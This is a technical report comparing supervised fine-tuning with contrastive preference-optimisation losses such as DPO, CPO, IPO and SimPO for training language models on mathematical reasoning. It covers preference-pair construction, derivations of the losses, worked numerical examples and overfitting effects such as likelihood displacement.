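# Contrastive preference optimisation versus supervised fine-tuning for language model reasoning

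## Reasoning traces, preference pairs and the two ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning and contrastive preference optimisation are two ways of further training a large language model to solve problems more reliably. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In contrastive preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, and the training favours the better solution in each pair. Researchers compare the two mostly on mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. The methods overlap in practice because many contrastive recipes begin with SFT or include an SFT component in the training objective.

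### One problem, three traces

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives this typical problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell in total? A language model usually writes out its working before answering, and these written steps are its reasoning trace, also known as a rationale or chain of thought. Here are three invented traces for the problem.

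| Trace | First step | Second step | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | In May she sold 48 ÷ 2 = 24 clips. | 48 + 24 = 72 | 72 |
| Wrong step, wrong answer | In May she sold 48 × 2 = 96 clips. | 48 + 96 = 144 | 144 |
| Faulty step, right answer | In May she sold 48 clips, and in April half as many, 24. | 24 + 48 = 72 | 72 |

The last trace swaps the months, but the total is still correct because the order of addition does not affect a sum. If the question had been about May alone, the same misreading would have led to 48 instead of 24.

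Studies define a reasoning step differently. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a step as a coherent piece of reasoning, such as a deduction or an intermediate conclusion, but notes that some training algorithms treat a whole response as a single step. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) treats each sentence as a step.

Most researchers sort good traces from bad by checking only the final answer. Pang and colleagues require an exact match with the answer in the dataset. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) extract the answer and compare strings of text. Exact matching works less well when a correct answer can take several forms. Singh, Su and Howard (2026), in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, therefore had a second language model judge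 whether two answers to a question about database tables meant the same thing. About 58% of the traces they generated with GPT-4o passed.

The first and third Natalia traces pass all of these checks, and the second fails them all. In this literature, a "positive" or "correct" trace is usually one with the right answer, which does not guarantee sound reasoning. Setlur and colleagues note that a positive trace may contain incorrect steps and a negative trace may contain correct ones. The second Natalia trace, for example, correctly adds 48 and 96 to get 144. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 but still answers correctly, because the question asks only for the absolute value of x. Another of the paper's examples reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

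Errors of this kind are common in models that deliberate at length before answering. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how each step in a trace depends on earlier ones, found that only 14.4% of erroneous steps in such models led to a wrong final answer. Most of the others belonged to lines of thought the model had abandoned. Because this figure is a share of steps, it can't be used to work out what share of traces with correct answers contain a mistake.

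### Training on good traces

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and appends it to the text. The probability of a whole trace is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a sequence with a probability of 0.36.

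The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a trace gets longer. A trace of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion. Researchers therefore use the natural logarithm of the product, called the log-probability of the sequence, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities and is about −21 for this trace. It never exceeds zero, and a value nearer zero means a more probable trace. Longer traces tend to have lower values simply because they contain more tokens.

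Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, raises the log-probability of the next token across an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning then applies the same objective to requests paired with good responses, which teaches the model to follow requests. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as is training on reasoning traces, which raises the log-probability of worked solutions to problems. When all the examples are good, "positive-only training" is a more precise name for the approach.

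Humans wrote the solutions in GSM8K, but a stronger model can also supply solutions for training. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes the traces and a smaller model, typically of 3 to 32 billion parameters, learns from them. These traces can be very long, so the usual practice is to cut them off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

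A model can also produce its own training examples. In rejection fine-tuning, researchers sample many traces from the model, discard those with wrong answers and run SFT on the rest. Setlur and colleagues first trained a model on solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then sampled 100 traces per problem from it and kept up to four that were correct and different from one another. On the Natalia problem, this procedure would discard the trace ending in 144 but could keep the other two, including the one that swaps the months.

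Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) also relies on automatic checks, but sampling continues throughout training. The model attempts a problem, receives a reward if its answer passes the check, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the rewarded ones. Hwang and colleagues note that SFT typically comes before reinforcement learning. It usually comes before preference training too, when developers use it.

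### Preference pairs and where rejected traces come from

Rejection fine-tuning discards failed traces, whereas contrastive training uses them in preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". For the Natalia problem, the trace ending in 72 could be the chosen response and the trace ending in 144 the rejected one. Contrastive training makes the chosen trace more probable relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, measures this change against a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training.

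Plain SFT has no way to mark a trace as rejected. Setlur and colleagues point out that running SFT on wrong traces would only encourage more errors. Leaving those traces out does not necessarily make them less likely either. When Pang and colleagues ran SFT on the chosen traces alone, the log-probability of the rejected traces also rose, and stayed close to that of the chosen ones. This may be partly because two attempts at the same problem share much of their wording.

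The most direct source of rejected traces is the model's own failures. Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions per problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat, split them by whether the final answer was correct, and formed ten pairs per problem, for roughly 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round of training. They used the human-written solution as the chosen response when a problem had no correct sample, and dropped problems that had no incorrect sample. A model may produce too few wrong answers as it improves, so they made the sampling more random in later rounds in the hope of still getting enough.

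A weaker model can also supply the rejected responses. Lahlou and colleagues took the worked solutions in GSM8K, stopped after each step and had a smaller language model write the next one. They used the dataset's own next step as the chosen response and the smaller model's step as the rejected one. They therefore paired single steps, whereas Pang and colleagues paired entire solutions. A weak model sometimes writes a valid step, so these pairs need a further check if every rejected step must be wrong.

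The method that takes the least compute is to corrupt a correct trace. Lahlou and colleagues also replaced every digit in a correct step with a random one, so that "48 ÷ 2 = 24" might become "91 ÷ 7 = 30". This requires no second model, but it produces mistakes that few real solvers would make, and the same researchers think a rejected step should ideally be almost correct. To get more plausible errors, Singh and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to alter the numbers, logic or entities in a correct trace until the conclusion was wrong, while keeping the text fluent and the format unchanged.

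A rejected response can be correct. The label means only that it is worse than the chosen response by some standard, such as length. *Thinking Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, pairs long reasoning as the chosen response with short reasoning as the rejected one.

Researchers also distinguish on-policy from off-policy data, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training. On-policy traces are sampled from that model, while off-policy traces come from another source, such as a person, another model, or a program that scrambles digits. A preference pair can mix the two, as in the standard DPO set-up of Setlur and colleagues, where a more capable model wrote the chosen trace and the model in training wrote the rejected one.

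Papers differ in how they use "on-policy" and "off-policy". *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (2024) describes DPO as off-policy because it learns from a dataset that exists before training starts. Even a model's own samples become off-policy in this sense, since the model changes with every update while the dataset stays the same. In the rest of this report, "on-policy" includes traces that researchers sampled from the model at the start of a training round.

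### Tests inside and outside the training distribution

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning on grade-school word problems, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. MATH tests competition problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory. MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning through multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. GSM8K is now easy for leading models. In 2024, Pang and colleagues already cited a score of 92% for GPT-4, and experiments that still use GSM8K generally involve smaller or older models.

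A test is in-distribution when its problems are new to the model but come from the same source as the training problems. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its problems differ from the training problems in some stated way, such as subject, difficulty or number of steps. Lahlou and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on its held-out problems, then on harder algebra questions, science questions and a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several words. Singh and colleagues trained on 1,920 questions that each required two tables. Their tests included 355 held-out questions from the same collection and 1,024 questions about databases from a different one. The label "OOD" covers all these shifts, and a gain on harder algebra would not imply a gain on science questions.

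### What "contrastive preference optimisation" refers to

The name "contrastive preference optimisation" has at least three uses. The broadest covers every method that trains a model directly on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) calls an algorithm contrastive if each update acts on the probabilities of both responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) describes "sequence-level contrastive methods", which encourage a model to give the preferred response more probability than the other. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) calls IPO, a close relative of DPO, a contrastive algorithm. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert puts DPO under another common heading, "direct alignment algorithms".

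Contrastive preference optimisation is also the name of one particular loss, the quantity that training minimises. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) devised it for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. For each sentence, they used automatic quality estimators to score a human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by their own model. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, even though the rejected translation was often good. The loss, abbreviated CPO, doesn't use DPO's reference model, which saves memory and time, and it adds an SFT term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. Singh and colleagues later applied CPO to reasoning traces.

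Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used the same name and abbreviation for a different method. It compares a genuine continuation of a text with several synthetic ones, including the model's own samples, continuations of unrelated prompts and versions cut short at a random point. It keeps a reference model and needs no human preference labels. They tested it on following instructions and continuing Wikipedia text, so their results are not direct evidence about reasoning. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024), which does concern reasoning, is also abbreviated to CPO.

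From here on, "contrastive preference optimisation", spelled out, means the whole family, and "CPO" means only the loss of Xu and colleagues.

### The comparison at issue

A contrastive method can beat SFT for reasons unrelated to rejected traces. Singh and colleagues trained one set of models on questions and bare answers, another on questions with correct traces, and others on pairs of correct and corrupted traces. The headline gains in their abstract are over the models trained on bare answers, so they combine the benefit of seeing good reasoning with any benefit of seeing bad reasoning. Isolating the effect of bad reasoning requires comparing the models trained on pairs with those trained on the correct traces alone. If one method learns from a model's own solutions and the other from human ones, a difference in results may also reflect the source of the traces. The comparison therefore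 needs to use the same problems and the same good traces for both methods, and vary only whether rejected traces are added.

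## The loss functions and what each one rewards

Each method's loss depends on the probabilities the model gives to the training traces, and the loss determines what a rejected trace contributes. In the formulas below, $x$ is the problem, $y_w$ is the chosen trace (the "winner"), $y_l$ is the rejected trace (the "loser"), and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to trace $y$ for problem $x$. Each formula gives the loss for one trace or one pair, and training averages it over the dataset.

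### Supervised fine-tuning

The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the good trace, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

Here $y_{w,t}$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{w,<t}$ is the tokens before it. The loss includes every token, even those in a faulty step. If the training set contains the Natalia trace that swaps April and May, SFT raises the probability of the swap along with the rest of the trace.

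A model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. An SFT update raises the score of the token in the trace in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's current probability. It lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. The increase is therefore 90 times as large for a trace token with probability 0.1 as for one with probability 0.99.

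SFT discourages some errors. Training on "In May she sold 48 ÷ 2" makes "÷" more likely after "48", which makes "×" less likely there. But the loss does not cover what follows "×" in a wrong trace. Those later tokens can become more likely too, because their wording is much the same as in the correct trace. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model on only the chosen responses from a dialogue dataset and found that the log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones. Pang and colleagues found the same in mathematics.

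### From a reward to the DPO loss

The derivation of DPO by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that approach, a model $\pi$ earns a reward $r(x,y)$ for each response and pays a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

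The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses and is zero when the two models are identical. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution. The objective can be rearranged into a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. The best model is therefore that distribution:

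$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales them so that they add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a 50% chance each, and their rewards are 0.1 and 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the better answer rises to 73%. With $\beta = 1$, it rises only to 52.5%.

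Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is the sum of a log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began, and a term that is the same for every response to the problem.

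The next ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into the probability that one item beats another:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Write $h_w$ for the chosen trace's log-ratio, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, and $h_l$ for the rejected trace's. Substituting these and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

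$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h_w - \beta h_l)$$

Some later papers misprint this formula. Singh and colleagues omit the leading minus sign, so minimising their version as written would favour the rejected trace.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio does not restrict which preferences a model can represent, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Two rewards that differ only by an amount fixed for each problem imply the same preferences and the same best model, and each group of rewards that differ only in this way contains exactly one log-ratio. The proof does not guarantee that training on a limited set of pairs will find the right model.

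DPO scores each trace by how much its probability has changed relative to the reference model, so the chosen trace can score higher than the rejected one and still be less probable. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared the average log-probability per token of the two responses in each of a DPO model's training pairs, and found that it was higher for the chosen response in only about half of the pairs.

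### CPO and four other variants

Xu and colleagues obtained CPO by replacing the reference model with a uniform one, which gives every response the same probability. The reference terms then cancel. They also added an SFT term, to keep the model close to the chosen responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

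The CPO paper justifies the uniform reference with a proof that the first term of the CPO loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant. The proof assumes an ideal reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 1 and therefore the rejected response a probability of 0, which makes the constant infinite. In practice, DPO's reference model is the model from the start of training, so the proof has little relevance to ordinary DPO.

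The experimental support is better, although it comes from translation. Xu and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with each loss. On one automatic quality estimator, the starting model scored 82.66 for translations out of English, SFT on the chosen translations 82.42, DPO 82.07 and CPO 85.74. Removing either part of the CPO loss lowered quality, and adding the SFT term to DPO improved it. Xu and colleagues had also used the estimator to help select the training pairs, which could favour CPO. But human raters also preferred CPO, scoring its Chinese-to-English translations 5.16 out of 6, against 4.86 for the starting model's.

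The table compares these losses with four other common ones. In the formulas, $\ell$ is the log-probability of a trace, $\bar\ell$ is its average per token, and $h$ is again the log-ratio to the reference model.

| Loss | Formula | Uses a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | $-\ell_w$ | No |
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h_w - \beta h_l)$ | Yes |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta \ell_w - \beta \ell_l) - \ell_w$ | No |
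| KTO, good trace | $\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(h_w - z))]$ | Yes |
| KTO, bad trace | $\lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z - h_l))]$ | Yes |
| IPO | $\left(h_w - h_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$ | Yes |
| ORPO | $-\bar\ell_w - \lambda\log\sigma(o_w - o_l)$ | No |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\bar\ell_w - \beta\bar\ell_l - \gamma)$ | No |

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) requires only a label of good or bad for each response, rather than pairs of responses. It compares each response's log-ratio with a baseline $z$, the KL divergence between the current model and the reference. KTO could suit reasoning data, where some problems yield only correct samples and so provide no pairs. *MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO to reasoning models to make them more factual.

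IPO sets a target for the gap between the two log-ratios and penalises the model for missing it in either direction. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to avoid assuming that scores for single responses can stand in for pairwise preferences. As *SLIME* (2026) explains, DPO's implicit reward tends towards infinity when one response always wins. This is common in reasoning pairs, because a trace that passes the answer check always beats one that fails.

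ORPO adds a contrastive term to the SFT loss, so it needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage beforehand. The term compares the odds of the two responses. In the table, $o$ stands for $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P = e^{\bar\ell}$ is a per-token average probability. Hong and colleagues gave the term a small weight, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 in their larger models.

SimPO replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin $\gamma$. It has no SFT term. Meng and colleagues chose the average because longer responses have lower total log-probabilities. CPO's contrastive term uses totals and has no reference model to offset this effect, so it is sensitive to length differences.

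### The gradients of SFT and DPO

The gradient of a loss shows how to change the parameters to lower it. Training moves in the direction of the negative gradient. If $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are again the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected traces, the negative gradients for SFT and DPO are:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \nabla_\theta \ell_w$$

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, w\, \big(\nabla_\theta \ell_w - \nabla_\theta \ell_l\big), \qquad w = \sigma(\beta h_l - \beta h_w)$$

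SFT pushes up the good trace. DPO pushes up the chosen trace and pushes down the rejected one, with equal weight on both. That weight, $w$, starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the model and the reference are still identical. It shrinks towards zero as the pair becomes well separated, and grows towards 1 if the model moves the wrong way. (The appendix of Rafailov and colleagues' paper swaps the two traces inside the weight, but the version in the main text is correct.)

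The reference model affects the gradient only through $w$. It reduces the update from pairs whose responses have already moved far enough apart, but does not pull the model back towards its starting point. This matters because a log-probability can fall without limit. Without this weight, Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. On summarisation, the resulting model produced little but the word "when" over and over.

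The CPO gradient combines the two:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = (1 + \beta w')\, \nabla_\theta \ell_w - \beta w'\, \nabla_\theta \ell_l$$

Here $w' = \sigma(\beta \ell_l - \beta \ell_w)$ depends on the probabilities themselves rather than on how they have changed. The SFT term keeps raising the chosen trace's probability, however well separated the pair becomes.

### Tokens that both traces share

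The correct Natalia trace begins "In May she sold 48 ÷ 2 = 24 clips", and the wrong one begins "In May she sold 48 × 2 = 96 clips". The two traces are identical up to and including "48". DPO raises the probability of these shared tokens as part of the chosen trace and lowers it by the same amount as part of the rejected one, so they receive no direct training. SFT raises the probability of all of them, and so does the SFT term in CPO.

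The traces split at the operator, where DPO favours "÷" over "×". Both then continue with "2 =", but the cancellation is only partial because the contexts now differ. DPO raises the probability of these tokens after "÷" and lowers it after "×". Both contexts share the same parameters, so the two updates interfere, and the downward one can also lower the probability of the chosen trace. Researchers have seen the probability of chosen responses fall in real training runs, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

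Singh and colleagues build each rejected trace by altering a copy of the chosen one, so the terms for everything before the first alteration cancel in the DPO loss. Step-level DPO moves the shared opening into the prompt, so the loss compares only what follows.

The terms for a shared opening cancel exactly only if both traces have equal weight. SimPO divides each trace's log-probability by its length, so the opening counts for more in the shorter trace. SimPO therefore pushes the opening's probability up overall when the chosen trace is shorter (say, 100 tokens against 200) and down when it is longer.

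### A worked example

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that both the model and the reference give the chosen trace a log-probability of −20 and the rejected trace −21. The table shows two possible results of training. In outcome A, both traces become less likely. In outcome B, the chosen trace becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

| | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
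| Log-probability of chosen trace | −20 | −22 | −10 |
| Log-probability of rejected trace | −21 | −43 | −31 |
| SFT loss | 20 | 22 | 10 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| CPO loss | 20.64 | 22.12 | 10.12 |

In outcome A, the chosen log-ratio is −22 − (−20) = −2 and the rejected log-ratio is −43 − (−21) = −22, a gap of 20. Multiplying the gap by $\beta$ gives 2, and $-\log\sigma(2)$ is 0.127. The DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127, even though the chosen trace is now only $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, times as likely as before.

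The gap is again 20 in outcome B, so the DPO loss on this pair is the same as in outcome A. In outcome A, the probability that the two traces lost must go to other responses, and the DPO loss does not depend on whether those are correct. The SFT and CPO losses, by contrast, both rise in A and fall in B.

In outcome A, CPO's contrastive term improves from 0.644 to 0.116, but the SFT term worsens by 2, which outweighs the gain. At the start, the total push on the chosen trace has a coefficient of 1.0475, compared with 0.0475 on the rejected trace. At this value of $\beta$, which Xu and colleagues also used, CPO as written is mostly SFT with a small contrastive addition.

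These losses are sums over the tokens of a trace. Software for SFT often averages over tokens instead, which can change whether the CPO loss rises or falls. If each trace has 100 tokens, the averaged SFT loss rises from 0.20 to 0.22 in outcome A. If CPO averages only its SFT term and leaves the contrastive term as a sum, its loss falls from 0.844 to 0.336. Averaging gives the SFT term a coefficient of 0.01, which is too small to prevent a drop in the chosen trace's probability. Two experiments labelled "CPO" may therefore weight the two terms very differently.

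If CPO averages both terms, its loss rises slightly, from 0.893 to 0.903. Averaging in DPO would shrink the gap from 20 to 0.2, so the loss would fall only from 0.693 to 0.683 unless $\beta$ were larger. This is one reason SimPO uses much larger values of $\beta$. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. Averaging also changes the balance between traces, because a sum gives long traces more influence than short ones.

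### Are SFT and DPO cases of one objective?

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that SFT, like DPO, is a special case of learning an implicit reward. Their derivation has four steps.

1. Treat the good traces as the work of an expert. Look for the model whose behaviour is closest to the expert's, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. An f-divergence, one of a family of measures of the difference between two distributions, defines "closest".
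2. Rewrite this as a search over rewards, using a function $f^*$ known as the convex conjugate of the chosen divergence:

$$-\min_r \Big[\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[f^*(-r)\big] + \max_\pi \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big]$$

3. Notice that the inner maximisation is the problem from which DPO starts. Its solution again ties the reward to a log-ratio between the model and the reference.
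4. Choose total variation as the divergence and set $f^*(t) = t$. Substituting the log-ratio for the reward leaves the log-probability of the expert's traces, plus terms that the derivation treats as constants. Maximising this is SFT.

The weakest step is the choice of total variation. Its conjugate equals $t$ only when $t$ lies between −½ and ½. The proof initially restricts the reward to the range where $f^*$ is defined, then drops the restriction, although a log-ratio can take any value. Without the restriction, $f^*(t) = t$ corresponds to a different measure, which is zero if the model matches the expert exactly and infinite otherwise. The derivation therefore connects SFT to exact imitation rather than to total variation. Exact imitation is a reasonable description of what SFT would achieve with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

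This correction also explains the paper's observation that the KL penalty has no effect on SFT updates, which Wang and colleagues address by lowering the learning rate. If anything short of an exact match makes the loss infinite, a finite penalty cannot change the solution. With Pearson's χ² divergence, whose conjugate is finite for every reward, the same derivation gives a different loss that includes a squared penalty on the log-ratio.

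The paper also assumes that the model at the start of training is already optimal for some reward. This is trivially true of any model that assigns every response nonzero probability, because the model is optimal for the reward defined as its log-ratio to the reference. SFT stays within the set of optimal models, as the paper concludes, but so would any other method, including random changes to the parameters.

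Treating the leftover terms as constants is mostly sound. The reference model's log-probability of a fixed trace never changes. The other term, the reward still to come after the trace ends, is constant for a finished trace. But long reasoning traces are often cut off at a length limit, and then this term may not be constant, because the expected reward from that point depends on how the model would continue.

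In both SFT and DPO, a model's probabilities can be read as a reward. SFT fits that reward to the expert's traces, while DPO fits it to comparisons between traces. In outcome A of the worked example, the same change to the model worsens the SFT loss and improves the DPO loss, so the two objectives are not the same.

Wang and colleagues ran into this conflict when they combined the methods. They first trained on a weighted sum of the two losses, but every setting they tried gave poor results. They then split the data for each method into four parts and alternated between the methods. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 7.0% after the first round of DPO, 5.1% after the next round of SFT, 11.3% after more DPO and 8.9% after more SFT. It did not recover after the final round of DPO, ending at 8.2%.

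These failures do not rule out combined losses, since Xu and colleagues got their best translations with one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a combination might work better when the expert's traces are closer to the best possible behaviour. Checked solutions to mathematics problems might be close enough, but Wang and colleagues ran training experiments only on instruction following.

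## Overfitting, and why the preferred trace can become less likely

A model overfits when further training improves its fit to the training examples but worsens its results on new ones. In preference training, "overfitting" can also refer to two other effects, which can occur while accuracy is still rising. The table separates the three. The preference margin, $h_w - h_l$ in the notation above, is the log-ratio of the chosen trace minus that of the rejected trace.

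| Effect | What happens | Sign in the training curves |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | SFT fits the exact wording of the training traces | Training traces keep getting more likely while other correct traces for the same problems get less likely |
| Unlimited margin | A contrastive loss keeps separating pairs that the model already separates | The margin on training pairs keeps growing after accuracy on held-out pairs has levelled off |
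| Likelihood displacement | The chosen trace itself loses probability | The chosen trace's log-probability drops below its starting value while the margin grows |

The training loss falls in all three cases, so a plot of the loss alone cannot tell them apart.

### Memorising demonstrations

The tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability have the most influence on an SFT update. A token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, about as much as 44 tokens with a probability of 0.9. In a trace from a human or a stronger model, some of these unlikely tokens belong to a better method and others only reflect the writer's phrasing. The model can lower the loss by learning when such a token is appropriate, which helps on new problems, or by memorising the exact sequence, which does not. Memorisation becomes more likely with each further epoch (pass over the data).

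Ren and Sutherland (2024) observed this in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They ran SFT on 5,000 examples from general chat datasets, using models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured the log-probability of the training responses and several alternatives every 25 updates. The training responses became steadily more likely, while ChatGPT's rephrasings of them became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. They attribute the reversal to two opposing effects. Training on a response also raises the probability of similar ones, but this effect weakens as the model learns the response. The downward pressure on all other responses, which arises because probabilities must sum to one, then dominates.

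Ren and Sutherland also measured the probability of answering one training question with the response to another. This probability rose throughout training, while the probability of giving an unrelated response from the test set eventually fell. They suggest that this is one source of hallucination after SFT, since the model may reuse facts or phrases from answers to other questions.

The evidence on reasoning traces is thinner, and it favours training for several epochs. In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 78,000 correct traces from an open dataset. (They are a different team from the one behind CPO.) Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose for about five epochs, then levelled off. A three-epoch run reached 76.7% and a separate five-epoch run reached 80.4%. The learning rate fell to zero over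 each run, so smaller updates may explain part of the levelling off. Neither run was long enough to show whether more repetition would do harm. Accuracy also does not measure the probability of alternative wordings, so the model could have been memorising wording while its accuracy rose.

Pang and colleagues found that SFT on GSM8K's human-written solutions raised Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy from 55.6% to 63.5%, while SFT on the model's own correct samples raised it to 65.2%. Training on the human solutions barely raised the log-probability of the model's own correct traces. Much of that training may therefore have gone into learning the human wording. But the set of model samples also had more traces per problem, which could account for the small difference in accuracy.

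### A margin with no upper limit

The argument that DPO overfits comes from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO as a remedy. It concerns the margin at which the DPO loss reaches its minimum. If one response beats another in a share $p$ of comparisons, that margin is:

$$h_w - h_l = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a response that wins 80% of the time, the logarithm is 1.39, and a larger $\beta$ gives a smaller margin. As $p$ approaches 1, the logarithm grows without limit. At $p = 1$, the optimal margin is infinite whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty from which DPO derives no longer restrains the model.

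The next table shows the probability of the winning response at the optimum when there are only two responses and the reference model gives each 50%. In the IPO row, the column values are for $\tau$, which is used in place of $\beta$.

| Loss and win rate | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, wins 80% | over 99.9% | 80% | 53.5% |
| DPO, wins 99% | over 99.9% | 99% | 61.3% |
| DPO, wins 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
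| IPO, wins 100% | 99.3% | 62.2% | 51.2% |

Small datasets cause the same problem even when preferences are uncertain. A response that people prefer 80% of the time has a 51% chance of winning three comparisons out of three, and a dataset that compares each pair only once always shows a win rate of 100%. When an answer check decides which reasoning trace is preferred, the true win rate is 100%.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the argument in a simulation with three possible responses and one comparison for each pair. DPO converged on the top-ranked response at every setting of the KL penalty, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. They think reinforcement learning with a separate reward model is less prone to this problem. Developers regularise the reward model, so it never assigns the infinite rewards that the data imply, and the KL penalty remains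 effective.

Real training runs stop long before the margin becomes infinite. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on a pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 at a margin of 20 and 0.01 at a margin of 46, so progress slows sharply. Making a wrong solution extremely unlikely is fine in itself. The risk is that the model can widen the margin by memorising details of the pair, while the loss does not directly limit how the probabilities of other responses change. The simulation involved no language model, so it cannot be used to estimate how much this reduces accuracy.

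### How a chosen trace loses probability

DPO often makes both traces less likely, as in the earlier example, where the chosen trace's log-probability fell from −20 to −22. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses over training, even though the loss has also fallen.

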